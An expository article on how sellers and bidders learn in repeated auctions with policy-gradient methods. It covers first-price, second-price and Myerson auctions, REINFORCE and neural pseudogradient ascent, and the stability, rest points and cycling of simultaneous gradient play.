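# When Sellers and Bidders Both Learn by Policy Gradient: Does the Learning Converge?

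## Auctions, bidding strategies and gradient learning

An auction is a way of selling an item to one of several buyers when the seller does not know how much each would pay. Governments sell radio spectrum and carbon permits by auction, and online platforms run billions of auctions a day, many of them for advertising space. Because the same buyers and sellers often meet again and the platforms store the bids, both sides can learn. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) surveys how sellers fit their prices to past bids and how bidders tune their bidding to past results. One early field experiment at Yahoo used bidding data to set a separate reserve price (the lowest price at which the seller will sell) for each search keyword.

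When sellers and bidders both learn, each side adapts to an opponent that is also adapting. The question is whether their strategies converge, and to what, when every learner uses policy gradient. This method repeatedly changes a strategy by a small amount in the direction estimated to increase expected payoff.

### Two auction formats

The rules of a sale, or mechanism, consist of an allocation rule, which determines who gets the item for given bids, and a payment rule, which determines what each bidder pays. Each bidder has a private value v, the most it would pay, and its utility is v minus the payment if it wins. The seller and the rivals can't see v, but in the standard model they know its distribution. F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) is the density. A bidding strategy is a function from values to bids, so a bidder that learns to bid must learn a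 bid for each possible value.

The running example has two bidders with independent values, each uniform on [0,1], and a seller who values the item at zero. On average, the higher of the two bidders' values is 2/3 and the lower is 1/3.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is optimal whatever the rivals do. A bid that differs from the value changes the result only if the best rival bid lies between the two. The bidder then wins at a loss if the bid was too high, or misses a profitable purchase if it was too low. When both bidders bid truthfully, the seller earns the lower value, which averages 1/3. The winner keeps the difference between the values, which also averages 1/3. Each bidder wins half the time, so each has an expected utility of 1/6.

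In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. Bidding the full value guarantees a utility of zero, so bidders shade, or bid below their value. How far a bidder should shade depends on how its rival bids. Suppose the rival bids half its value. A bidder with value v who bids b, where b is at most 1/2, wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b. This has probability 2b, so the bidder's expected utility is 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half of one's value is therefore the best response to a rival who does the same.

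In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. With private information, the corresponding concept is the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder's bid maximises its expected utility at almost every value it might have, averaged over its rivals' possible values. Vickrey derived the equilibrium for first-price auctions with uniformly distributed values in 1961, as *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (2023) notes. In the general formula for bidders with the same value distribution, restated in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026), each bidder bids the expected highest rival value, given that this value is below its own. With n bidders and uniformly distributed values, a bidder with value v bids (n − 1)v/n, so bidders shade their bids less when they have more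 rivals.

The seller's revenue at v/2 is half of 2/3, which is 1/3 again. The two revenues match because of a result called revenue equivalence. If all bidders share one value distribution, any auction that gives the item to the highest bidder and charges nothing for a winning bid of zero has the same expected revenue, provided the bidders play a symmetric equilibrium in which bids rise with values. The result does not cover how bidders find the equilibrium, which differs greatly between formats. In a second-price auction, truthful bidding is optimal whatever the others bid, while in a first-price auction, bidding v/2 is right only against a rival that also bids half its value. Large advertising platforms mostly used second-price auctions until recently, but first-price auctions are becoming more common, so learning to bid matters more than it did.

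### Reserve prices and the Myerson auction

In 1990 New Zealand sold spectrum licences by second-price auction without reserve prices. The government had expected about NZ$250 million and collected about NZ$36 million, because on many licences the second-highest bid was far below the highest. A reserve price guards against this, but the licence goes unsold if no bid reaches it.

The trade-off is easiest to see with one buyer and a take-it-or-leave-it price r. Revenue is r(1 − F(r)), which for a uniform value is r(1 − r), with a maximum of 1/4 at r = 1/2. In general, raising the price slightly earns a little more from the buyers who remain, a share 1 − F(r), and loses r from those who drop out, in proportion to f(r). The two effects balance where r − (1 − F(r))/f(r) = 0. The same expression evaluated at a bidder's value,

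ψ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

is the bidder's virtual value. For the uniform distribution it is 2v − 1.

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, showed that the same function also solves the problem with many bidders. He first narrowed the search to incentive-compatible mechanisms, in which no bidder gains by misreporting its value while the rules stay fixed. The second-price auction has this property, unlike the first-price auction. Given any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, the seller can instead ask bidders for their values and place their equilibrium bids for them. Bidders then have no reason to misreport, and the outcomes are unchanged. In the running example, the seller would halve each report and charge the winner the halved figure. Considering only incentive-compatible mechanisms therefore excludes no equilibrium outcome, a result called the revelation principle.

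In any such mechanism, if a bidder with value zero pays nothing, a bidder's expected payment equals the expected product of its virtual value and its chance of winning. Revenue is therefore highest when the seller gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeps it if every virtual value is negative. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. This works when ψ rises with v; otherwise Myerson first flattens ψ where it falls.

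When two bidders' values are uniform on [0, 1], the virtual value 2v − 1 increases with v and is negative below 1/2, so the revenue-maximising auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2. Both values fall below the reserve a quarter of the time, and the item goes unsold. Expected revenue is 5/12, the average of 2m − 1, where m is the higher value and unsold cases count as zero.

| Format | Equilibrium bid | Chance of a sale | Revenue | Utility per bidder | Total welfare |
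|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, no reserve | v | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| First-price, no reserve | v/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Myerson (second-price, reserve 1/2) | v | 3/4 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 7/12 |

The reserve raises revenue by a quarter and halves each bidder's utility, so bidders have a lot to gain from a lower reserve. The reserve depends on what the seller believes about them.

That dependence is stronger when bidders differ. If a bidder's value v is uniform up to a maximum t, its virtual value is 2v − t. When t is 1 for one bidder and 2 for another, values of 0.8 and 1.2 give virtual values of 0.6 and 0.4, so the first bidder wins despite valuing the item less. Myerson explains this handicap as a way to discourage strong bidders from understating high values. It also means that a bidder would gain from appearing weak, but within a single sale it can't, because the seller's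 beliefs are already fixed. If the seller estimates F from past bids, however, those bids affect the rules of later sales. As Nedelec and colleagues point out, a bidder that returns every day may then do better by bidding below its value, even though each sale taken alone is incentive compatible.

### The gradient update

Let θ stand for the parameters of a strategy and U(θ) for its expected payoff. A single learner facing a fixed environment repeats the step

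θ ← θ + η · ∂U/∂θ,

where η is a small step size. Real bidders have no formula for U and estimate the derivative from sampled bids. With a smooth payoff and small enough steps, the learner climbs until the ground is flat.

With several learners, player i's payoff depends on everyone's parameters, and each player runs

θᵢ ← θᵢ + ηᵢ · ∂Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)/∂θᵢ,

where θ₋ᵢ collects the parameters of the others. This is simultaneous gradient play. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) sets it out in this general form, with a separate step size for each player and with gradients that may be exact or noisy but right on average. The derivative runs over the player's own parameters only and treats the others as fixed; call it the direct gradient. The others are of course not fixed, since they are taking steps of their own.

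The running example shows what difference that makes. When both bidders in the first-price auction are restricted to linear shading, each bids a fixed fraction of its value. If one bidder uses the fraction a and the rival uses c, the first bidder's expected utility is a(1 − a)/(3c) when a is at most c, and (1 − a)(1/2 − c²/(6a²)) when a is larger. If the rival always bids a quarter of its value, a learner that also starts at a quarter climbs to the best reply, a fraction of about 0.33, and stops there. If the rival also learns from the same start, its bids rise, so 0.33 stops being the best reply and both bidders go past it. While their fractions are equal, each has the direct gradient (1 − 2a)/(3a), which is zero only at a = 1/2, the equilibrium where they both stop.

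Their payoffs fall, from an expected utility of 1/4 each when both are at a quarter to 1/6 each when both are at a half. Each step raised the learner's own expected utility against the other's current strategy, but it also lowered the other's utility, and both ended up worse off. So unlike in single-agent learning, a rising payoff here is not evidence of progress, nor is a falling one evidence of failure.

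Nothing requires the strategy to be linear. Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, let the bid at every value move separately. If both bidders use an increasing strategy α(v), the gradient at value v is

−v + (v − α(v))/α′(v).

The first term is the cost of bidding slightly more, which the bidder pays when it wins, with probability v. The second is the surplus from winning, v − α(v), times the extra chance of winning. When the strategy is flat (small α′), the rival's bids are close together, so a slightly higher bid beats many more of them. At α(v) = v/2 the two terms cancel for every v.

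### Who is learning

Most of the theory concerns bidders who learn while the rules stay fixed, so each bidder's best strategy changes only because other bidders change theirs. Price competition between sellers has the same structure, since the lowest price wins under a fixed rule. Bichler and colleagues analyze it with the same equations as the first-price auction, with costs in place of values.

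A different problem arises when the seller learns the rules from the bids while the bidders learn to bid. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews learned mechanisms in which one neural network turns bids into an allocation and another turns them into payments. Training raises expected revenue and penalises whatever a bidder could gain by misreporting, but the bidders are samples from a value distribution and do not learn. In *Applying Opponent Modeling for Automatic Bidding in Online Repeated Auctions* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2024), both sides learn. In each round the seller announces the current parameters of its mechanism, the bidders bid, and everyone updates. Each update by the seller changes the game for the bidders, whose own updates change the data the seller learns from.

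This matters more when the same bidders keep returning to the same seller. Nedelec and colleagues contrast eBay, where a typical buyer joins only a few auctions and has no reason to care about future rules, with display advertising, where a few intermediaries bid billions of times in the same seller's auctions.

In still other markets, such as stock exchanges, buyers and sellers both submit offers, and a rule that stays fixed during play matches them. Each seller has a private cost and asks for more than that, just as each buyer bids less than its value. If both sides shade their offers too much, trades that would have benefited both do not happen.

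### What "converge" can mean

A claim that learning converges can mean different things. Last-iterate convergence means that the strategies in use settle down. Time-average convergence means that the average of play over time approaches a limit or a set, which can happen while the strategies themselves keep circling. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) observes that most guarantees are of the weaker, time-average kind.

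In a market the gap can be large, because average prices or bids are a poor guide to average payoffs when payoffs are nonlinear. In the running example, a seller who alternates between reserves of 0 and 1 has an average reserve of 1/2, which is the revenue-maximising reserve. But this seller earns 1/3 in one round and nothing in the next, an average of 1/6, while a seller who keeps the reserve at 1/2 earns an average of 5/12.

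Average strategies are more informative when payoffs are linear, as they are when a strategy is a list of probabilities over a few actions. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove that if each player's payoff is linear both in its own strategy and in the joint strategy of its opponents, one can convert a learning rule whose averages converge into a new rule whose actual strategies converge. The original rule's strategies may still fail to converge.

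Convergence alone does not show that the limit is an equilibrium, because a zero gradient means only that no small change in strategy helps. Bichler and colleagues prove two theorems. One shows that the strategies in use converge to a unique limit, and the other establishes when that limit is an equilibrium. Software usually picks bids from a grid, and Bürgermeister and colleagues note that the grid itself removes the unique equilibrium in non-random strategies, so learning on it can be expected to approach only a set of randomised ones.

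Gradient learning can easily stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. This happens in the Myerson auction with a reserve of 1/2 if both bidders bid 40 per cent of their value. Neither bid ever reaches the reserve, so neither bidder wins, and bidding 39 or 41 per cent makes no difference. Every gradient is zero, so the learning has converged in the narrow sense. Yet either bidder could earn 1/8 on average by bidding its true value while the other kept its strategy, which a learner that tries only small changes will not discover.

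## Exploration policies: learning a distribution over strategies

The two bidders stuck at 40 per cent of their value in the Myerson auction could escape if one of them tried larger changes. Suppose one bidder draws its shading factor, the fraction of its value that it bids, from a normal distribution with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1. About one factor in six then exceeds 0.5, so the bidder sometimes bids above the reserve when its value is high. It wins some sales at a profit, which is evidence that higher factors are more profitable. Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, call a probability distribution over strategies an exploration policy. The bidder samples strategies from the distribution and tunes its parameters. They devised exploration policies for a bidder facing a seller that learns its rules from the bids, but the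 method also solves a problem that arises in any auction, even one with fixed rules.

### Why the slope of a realised payoff misleads

A real bidder sees the results of individual sales, not its expected payoff. Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction has a value of 1 and its rival bids 0.5. The bidder's payoff is zero for any bid b below 0.5 and 1 − b for any bid above it. Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler (2023) point out in *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* that the slope of the payoff with respect to the bid is therefore zero when the bidder loses and −1 when it wins. Bidding more helps only when it takes the bid past 0.5, where the payoff jumps from zero to about 0.5, and neither slope includes that jump.

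Averaging over many sales does not help. In the running example, a bidder with value v whose rival bids half its own value has an expected utility of 2b(v − b), with slope 2v − 4b. The bidder wins with probability 2b, so its realised slopes average −2b. This average leaves out 2(v − b), which is the surplus from winning, v − b, times 2, the rate at which the chance of winning rises with the bid. Without that term, the average slope is negative at any positive bid, so a bidder that follows it keeps lowering its bid. Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*, used these slopes to train neural networks to bid, computing them by backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives through a network. All the bidders ended up bidding zero at every value.

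### The score-function identity

The remedy is to differentiate the probability of each strategy instead of its payoff. Let λ be the shading factor, p(λ; θ) its density under an exploration policy with parameters θ, and U(λ) the payoff from using λ. The bidder wants to raise the average payoff J(θ) = ∫ U(λ) p(λ; θ) dλ. Only p depends on θ, and the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, so

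∂J/∂θ = ∫ U(λ) · ∂p(λ; θ)/∂θ dλ = E[ U(λ) · ∂ log p(λ; θ)/∂θ ].

The right-hand side contains no derivative of U, so jumps in the payoff do no harm. The term ∂ log p/∂θ has the name "score", and the algorithm that follows this estimate is REINFORCE. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², log p is −(λ − m)²/(2s²) plus a term that does not involve m. The gradient in m is therefore

∂J/∂m = E[ U(λ) · (λ − m)/s² ].

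For example, suppose the rival again bids half its value, and the learner starts with m = 0.4 and s = 0.1. The learner draws two factors, 0.5 and 0.3, uses each for a large batch of sales, and records average utilities of 0.167 and 0.140. The weights (λ − m)/s² are 10 and −10, so the weighted utilities are 1.67 and −1.40, and their average is 0.133. This matches the exact slope of the learner's expected utility at 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the mean moves from 0.4 to about 0.413, towards the best reply of 0.5.

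The average was accurate only because the two draws balanced each other. A learner that had drawn only 0.3 would have estimated a gradient of −1.40 and cut its bids. To reduce this noise, the learner subtracts a baseline from every payoff before multiplying by the weight (λ − m)/s². The weight averages zero, so a baseline that does not depend on the draw leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If the baseline is the utility of the current mean strategy, 0.160, the products become 0.07 and 0.20. They still average 0.133, but each draw alone now gives an estimate with the correct sign.

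### A rival who always bids 0.5

Now return to the bidder with value 1 and a rival who always bids 0.5. The exact best reply is to bid just above 0.5, for a payoff of almost 0.5. Suppose instead that the bidder draws each bid from a normal distribution with mean m and spread (standard deviation) s. Raising m slightly has two effects: the bidder pays more whenever it wins, and a few bids that would have fallen just short now win and gain 0.5 each. The gradient of the average payoff is therefore

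0.5 × (density of the bid at 0.5) − (probability of winning).

Realised slopes leave out the first term. The gradient is positive when m is low and negative when m is high, with a single zero in between, so the mean settles there.

| Spread s | Mean where learning stops | Chance of winning | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 90% | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 99% | 0.47 |
| No randomness | just above 0.5 | 100% | just under 0.5 |

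An exploring bidder needs to aim above 0.5, because a bid slightly below 0.5 forfeits the whole surplus, while a bid slightly above it costs only the excess. Permanent exploration therefore moves the rest point, the strategy at which gradient steps no longer change anything. The learner with a spread of 0.1 has converged, but its mean is not the best reply, and more data will not change that. Most of its shortfall comes from the displaced mean, since bidding exactly 0.63 every time would win every sale but earn only 0.37.

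The displacement can also be downwards. With a spread of 0.5, a high mean would produce many bids above the bidder's value, so the best mean is about 0.35, below the rival's bid. The size of the displacement also depends on how the rival bids. When the rival bids half of a uniformly distributed value, its bids vary from sale to sale, so the expected payoff has no jump. A learner that draws its shading factor with a spread of 0.1 then settles at a mean of about 0.48 instead of 0.5, because overbidding lowers the expected payoff more than underbidding by the same amount.

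A rival's exploration also affects a bidder's best bid. If the rival's bids vary around 0.5 with a spread of 0.1 and the bidder does not randomise, the bidder's best bid is about 0.61. *Side-by-side first-price auctions with imperfect bidders* (Heymann, 2025) models two agents that bid for the same buyer against fixed outside competition. Each agent's bid is its best reply multiplied by random noise, which may come from clumsy execution or deliberate exploration, and the noise distribution enters the equilibrium condition. Heymann proves that if the noise distributions have a suitable shape, agents that take turns adopting exact best replies converge to a single equilibrium. In some examples where the noise can only lower a bid, any bid between 1/2 and 2/3 of the value is an equilibrium. These results concern full best replies, not gradient steps, but they show that exploration can affect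 the number of equilibria as well as their position.

### Fixed or shrinking exploration

Against a rival that never changes, a bidder can start with a wide spread and narrow it gradually, ending close to the exact best reply. But a narrow spread can leave the bidder unable to adapt if the rival later changes its bid. Suppose the rival in the example raises its bid from 0.5 to 0.6. The bidder with a spread of 0.1 still wins about 60 per cent of the sales, and its mean climbs to about 0.71. The bidder with a spread of 0.01 has a mean of 0.52 and would need a draw more than seven standard deviations above it to win. In practice it never wins, so its estimated gradient is zero, its mean stays at 0.52, and it earns nothing.

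Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues keep the variance fixed so that the bidder never stops exploring and can respond if the seller changes its method. In their single-item experiments with linear shading, the variance is 0.005, which is a standard deviation of about 0.07. They acknowledge that a smaller variance would earn the bidder more but make it less able to respond to such changes.

Narrowing the spread also makes the gradient harder to estimate. The weight (λ − m)/s² has a standard deviation of 1/s, so dividing the spread by ten multiplies the typical weight by ten. Kohring and colleagues found that the variance of REINFORCE's estimates rose rapidly as the strategies approached the non-random equilibrium. A good baseline offsets part of this increase, since payoffs differ less when the draws are close together.

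A learner can use the score-function identity to tune the spread s along with the mean m, but then s may shrink before m converges. A common safeguard is an entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness that keeps s from shrinking to zero. The bonus changes the learner's objective, so it generally moves the rest point.

Whether to shrink exploration over time or keep it permanently depends on whether the other side is still learning. If the seller's rules are fixed and the rivals are settling down, slowly shrinking the spread sacrifices little and gains precision. If the seller may recompute its reserve price next week, some permanent exploration is probably worthwhile. But if everyone explores permanently, the market can at best settle near an equilibrium of the original game, at a point that depends on everyone's exploration noise.

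### Perturbing the weights of a network

A neural network that maps values to bids can represent far more strategies than a single shading factor, and there are two ways to make it explore. In *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023), the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for each value, and the bidder draws its bid from that distribution. REINFORCE then applies directly, with bids in place of shading factors.

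The alternative is to add the noise to the network's weights. This is the method of evolution strategies, which *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied to large learning problems. If θ is the vector of weights and each perturbation ε is normal with variance σ² in every coordinate, the same identity gives the gradient of the average payoff as

E[ U(θ + ε) · ε/σ² ].

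This is the earlier formula with the weight vector in place of the mean factor and ε in place of λ − m. The two estimates are identical for a network whose only weight is the shading factor.

Heidekrüger and colleagues built Neural Pseudogradient Ascent (NPGA) on this estimate. It trains bidders by self-play, meaning that they learn by playing against each other's current strategies. Each bidder has a small network with two hidden layers of ten nodes, and training begins by fitting the networks to truthful bidding. Without this step, a network might start by bidding zero at every value and never recover. Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues, in *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*, set out each iteration as follows:

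1. Draw a large batch of values for all bidders (Heidekrüger and colleagues used about 260,000 simulated auctions) and compute each bidder's average utility under the current strategies. This is the baseline.
2. For each bidder, make 64 copies of its network and add random noise to the weights of each copy.
3. Play every copy against the other bidders' current, unperturbed networks, and subtract the baseline from its average utility. Call the result the copy's fitness.
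4. Multiply each copy's noise by its fitness, sum over the copies and divide by 64σ². This is the gradient estimate.
5. Move every bidder's weights along its own estimate and start again.

In the symmetric version, all bidders share one network and one update. In either version each bidder follows its own direct gradient.

NPGA uses noise only to estimate the gradient, and the bidder plays the unperturbed network. In the fixed-rival example, such a learner with a noise level of 0.1 would still settle on 0.63, but it would then bid exactly 0.63 and win every time. The displacement remains because NPGA's estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed payoff, not of the original one. Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues show that in a symmetric auction whose expected payoffs vary smoothly with the bids, an equilibrium of the smoothed game is an approximate equilibrium of the game without noise.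 The most a bidder could gain by deviating is proportional to σ times the square root of the number of weights.

### How accurate NPGA is

Heidekrüger and colleagues tested NPGA on first-price auctions with known equilibria, where values were either uniform on [0, 10] or normal with mean 15 and standard deviation 10. The bid errors below are from those experiments and measure the typical distance (root mean square) between the learned and equilibrium bids. The losses are from Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues and measure the share of utility a bidder loses by using the learned strategy against rivals who play the equilibrium.

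| Bidders | Uniform: bid error | Uniform: utility lost | Normal: bid error | Normal: utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.01% | 0.37 | 0.15% |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.17% | 0.45 | 0.37% |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.34% | 0.88 | 1.29% |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.84% | 1.88 | 3.14% |

In second-price auctions NPGA found truthful bidding, with every error measure below 0.0001.

The fit gets worse as bidders are added, mainly at low values. With ten bidders and uniform values, a bidder whose value is in the middle of the range wins about one auction in 500 at equilibrium, so the data contain little information about what it should bid. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* similarly attributes slow convergence with three or more bidders to the weak gradient of bidders with low values, who rarely win. Mistakes at low values reduce average utility only slightly, so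 a strategy can be visibly wrong there and still lose only 3 per cent of its utility. Average utility is therefore a lenient test of whether the strategies have reached the equilibrium.

These results were better than expected from general theory, since gradient play in games often fails to converge. In October 2026, Bürgermeister and colleagues still called a full theory of gradient learning in first-price auctions an open problem.

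### Smoothing the auction instead

Kohring and colleagues compared NPGA and REINFORCE with a third approach, which smooths the auction instead of the bidder's strategy. During training, bidder i gets a share of the item proportional to exp(bᵢ/τ) and pays the same share of the price, whereas normally the highest bidder takes the whole item. Here bᵢ is the bid, and the temperature τ sets the strength of the smoothing. A small change in a bid then changes the payoff only slightly, so backpropagation works.

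After 2,000 iterations on a first-price auction with values uniform on [0, 1], the bid error was 0.005 for the smoothed auction, 0.011 for NPGA and 0.021 for REINFORCE. NPGA was slower, taking 0.155 seconds per iteration against 0.009 for each of the others, because it must evaluate 64 copies of every network. With eight items for sale at once, the errors rose to 0.036, 0.104 and 0.187, respectively. However, the smoothed auction requires a formula for the auction rules, whereas NPGA and REINFORCE need only the outcomes.

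Smoothing the auction also shifts the rest point. At a temperature of 0.01, the bidder facing a constant rival bid of 0.5 would settle at about 0.54. Kohring and colleagues prove that the error from smoothing shrinks in proportion to the temperature. But as the temperature falls, the slope near the original jump becomes very steep and the estimates noisier. In their experiments, temperatures just below 0.01 worked best.

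### Policy-gradient self-play with standard algorithms

Other researchers have used general-purpose learning algorithms, most commonly Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO extends REINFORCE by limiting how far one update can move the policy and by training a second network, whose payoff predictions serve as a baseline. *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used PPO and a related self-play method on auctions with known equilibria, including auctions with symmetric and asymmetric bidders, with private and interdependent values, and with several rounds. The learned strategies came close to the known equilibria, in the sense that each was nearly a best reply to the others.

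Naboulsi (2026), in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, ran a broader comparison on small takeover auctions, in which two bidders have noisy estimates of a target company's value and choose from a few possible bids. The comparison measured exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to a best reply. In an auction with five possible values and six bid levels, PPO reached 0.016 and a variant called Phasic Policy Gradient reached 0.013. A plainer deep policy-gradient method did much worse, at 0.213. An exact solver did better than all of them, reaching 0.0037 in 69 seconds, while PPO took about 300 seconds. The learning methods become attractive only when the game is too large to solve exactly.

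Those scores describe strategies averaged over the second half of training, not the final strategies. In a separate check on the same auction, PPO's averaged strategy had an exploitability of 0.021 and its final strategy 0.052. When the step size was too large, the plainer method's final strategies cycled at an exploitability of about 0.40, and a smaller step size stopped the cycling. Naboulsi also scored each bidder on its profit minus its rival's, which makes the game zero-sum and gives each bidder a reason to hurt its rival. The equilibrium therefore differs from the original auction's, and bidders who care only about their own profit might learn either more or less smoothly than these did.

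## Rest points, stability and cycles

In the takeover auctions that Naboulsi studied, a smaller step size stopped the cycling. But some learners circle an equilibrium at any step size, and others settle at a point where one of them could hardly do worse. Telling these cases apart requires finding where all the gradients are zero and then checking how they change near those points.

### Where learning can stop

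A rest point of simultaneous gradient play is a set of strategies at which every player's direct gradient is zero. If payoffs are smooth and no strategy is at the edge of its permitted range, every equilibrium is a rest point, since a player with a non-zero gradient could gain from a small change in strategy. But a rest point need not be an equilibrium. For example, the bidders who bid 40 per cent of their value in the Myerson auction stop adjusting their bids because their payoffs are flat there.

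A player can also rest on a peak that is not the highest one. Suppose 80 per cent of buyers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 20 per cent have values spread evenly between 2 and 3. A seller that posts a price r below 1 earns r(1 − 0.8r) per buyer, which peaks at 0.3125 when r = 0.625. A price of 2 would earn 0.4, but revenue falls to 0.2 at a price of 1, so a seller that starts below 1 moves to 0.625 and stays there. If no player can gain by a small change to its own strategy, the strategies form a local Nash equilibrium.

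Learning can even settle at a player's worst response to the other player. Let player 1 choose x and player 2 choose y. Player 2's payoff is x² + 2xy + y²/2, and player 1's is the negative of that. The direct gradients are −2x − 2y for player 1 and 2x + y for player 2, and both are zero only at x = y = 0. When x = 0, player 2 earns y²/2, so y = 0 is its worst choice. Yet with any step size below 0.5, learning converges to this point from every starting point. When y rises a little, player 1 lowers x, and once x is low enough, player 2's gradient turns negative and y falls again. In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry construct a continuum of such games, some zero-sum and some not.

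### The game Jacobian

The game Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the two direct gradients, g₁ and g₂. Its first row is (∂g₁/∂x, ∂g₁/∂y) and its second is (∂g₂/∂x, ∂g₂/∂y). The diagonal entries measure how each player's payoff curves in its own strategy, and the off-diagonal entries measure how a change in one player's strategy changes the other's gradient.

Close to a rest point, a small displacement z changes at the rate Jz when learning runs in continuous time. The eigenvalues of J are the numbers μ for which Jz = μz for some non-zero z, and they may be complex. The real part of μ is the rate at which the displacement grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part is the speed at which it rotates. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, learning that starts close enough to the rest point converges to it. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, learning moves away from the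 rest point from almost every nearby starting point.

With steps of size h, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 + hμ instead. Convergence then requires |1 + hμ| < 1 for every eigenvalue. For μ = −p ± iq this means

h < 2p/(p² + q²).

Learning converges with a small enough step if p is positive, but the step must be very small when rotation is fast and damping is weak. No step size gives convergence if p is zero.

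The running example, the first-price auction, passes this test. Suppose two bidders with linear shading learn separately, and the first bids a slightly higher fraction of its value than the second. Near the equilibrium at 1/2, the matrix of second derivatives of their utilities has rows (−10/3, 2) and (0, −4/3). (The roles swap when the second bidder bids the higher fraction.) The eigenvalues are −10/3 and −4/3, so if the bidders share a step size below 0.6, they approach 1/2 without circling.

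This matrix is not symmetric. For a single learner, J contains the second derivatives of one function, and it is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues, which rule out rotation. In a game, ∂g₁/∂y comes from player 1's payoff and ∂g₂/∂x from player 2's. When the players' interests differ, the two entries can even have opposite signs. For example, a higher y can push x up while a higher x pushes y down.

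J is symmetric everywhere only in potential games, where a single function has the same derivatives as each player's payoff. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry show that in these games, gradient play with small enough steps cannot cycle and every attracting rest point is a local equilibrium.

### Two learners that circle

The simplest game with opposite signs gives player 1 the payoff xy and player 2 the payoff −xy. The direct gradients are y and −x. The only rest point is x = y = 0, which is also the equilibrium, and the eigenvalues of J are i and −i. In continuous time x² + y² changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the pair circles at a constant distance from the equilibrium. With steps of size h, the new squared distance is

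(x + hy)² + (y − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

and the distance grows by the factor √(1 + h²) at every step. When h = 0.1, it grows by 37 per cent per lap and doubles in about 139 steps. A step ten times smaller reduces the growth to about 3 per cent per lap, but no fixed step removes it. If the players shrink their steps over time fast enough for the sum of h² to be finite, they end up circling at a fixed distance.

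In a market version, suppose a buyer inspects a share p of deliveries and a seller ships defective goods in a share d of them. An inspection costs 0.2 and catching a defect is worth 1, so the buyer gains p(d − 0.2) from inspecting. The seller saves 0.3 on each defective delivery and loses 1 if the buyer catches it, so it gains d(0.3 − p) from shipping defective goods. Both gradients are zero when the buyer inspects 30 per cent of deliveries and 20 per cent are defective. With x = p − 0.3 and y = d − 0.2, the gradients are exactly y for the buyer and −x for the seller.

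When more than a fifth of deliveries are defective, the buyer inspects more. Eventually the seller improves its quality, the buyer inspects less, and the seller lowers quality again. If the pair starts 5 percentage points from the rest point and h is 0.1, the swings grow until the defect rate reaches zero after roughly 300 steps. Until then, the defect rate averages close to 20 per cent and the inspection rate close to 30 per cent, but neither stays near its average for long.

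A little friction can make the market settle. Suppose that, because of habit, each side's payoff falls by 0.05 times the square of its deviation from its usual rate. The eigenvalues become −0.1 ± i and the step-size limit becomes 0.198, so the market spirals inwards with h = 0.1 and outwards with h = 0.2. Whether such a market settles therefore depends on friction and step size, which an equilibrium analysis would normally leave out.

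Discrete steps matter outside this example too. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three learning rules that become identical as the steps shrink to zero but can behave very differently in discrete time, even in symmetric games with two players and two actions. With more players, gradient play can be chaotic rather than cycle. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry point out that the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, is the gradient play of a three-player game.

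### What the general theorems rule out

Perhaps a cleverer learning rule would converge in every game. Several theorems rule this out, each for a different class of rules.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule uncoupled if a player's change of strategy can depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoff function, but not on the payoff functions of others. Following the direct gradient is uncoupled because a bidder does not need to know what the item is worth to its rival. Their theorem concerns families of games in which every game has exactly one equilibrium. It shows that there is a game for which, if a family contains all slight variations of that game, no uncoupled rule converges to the equilibrium in every member of the family. The theorem applies to rules that are smooth, deterministic and continuous in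 time, that use no memory beyond the current strategies, and whose convergence must pass the eigenvalue test.

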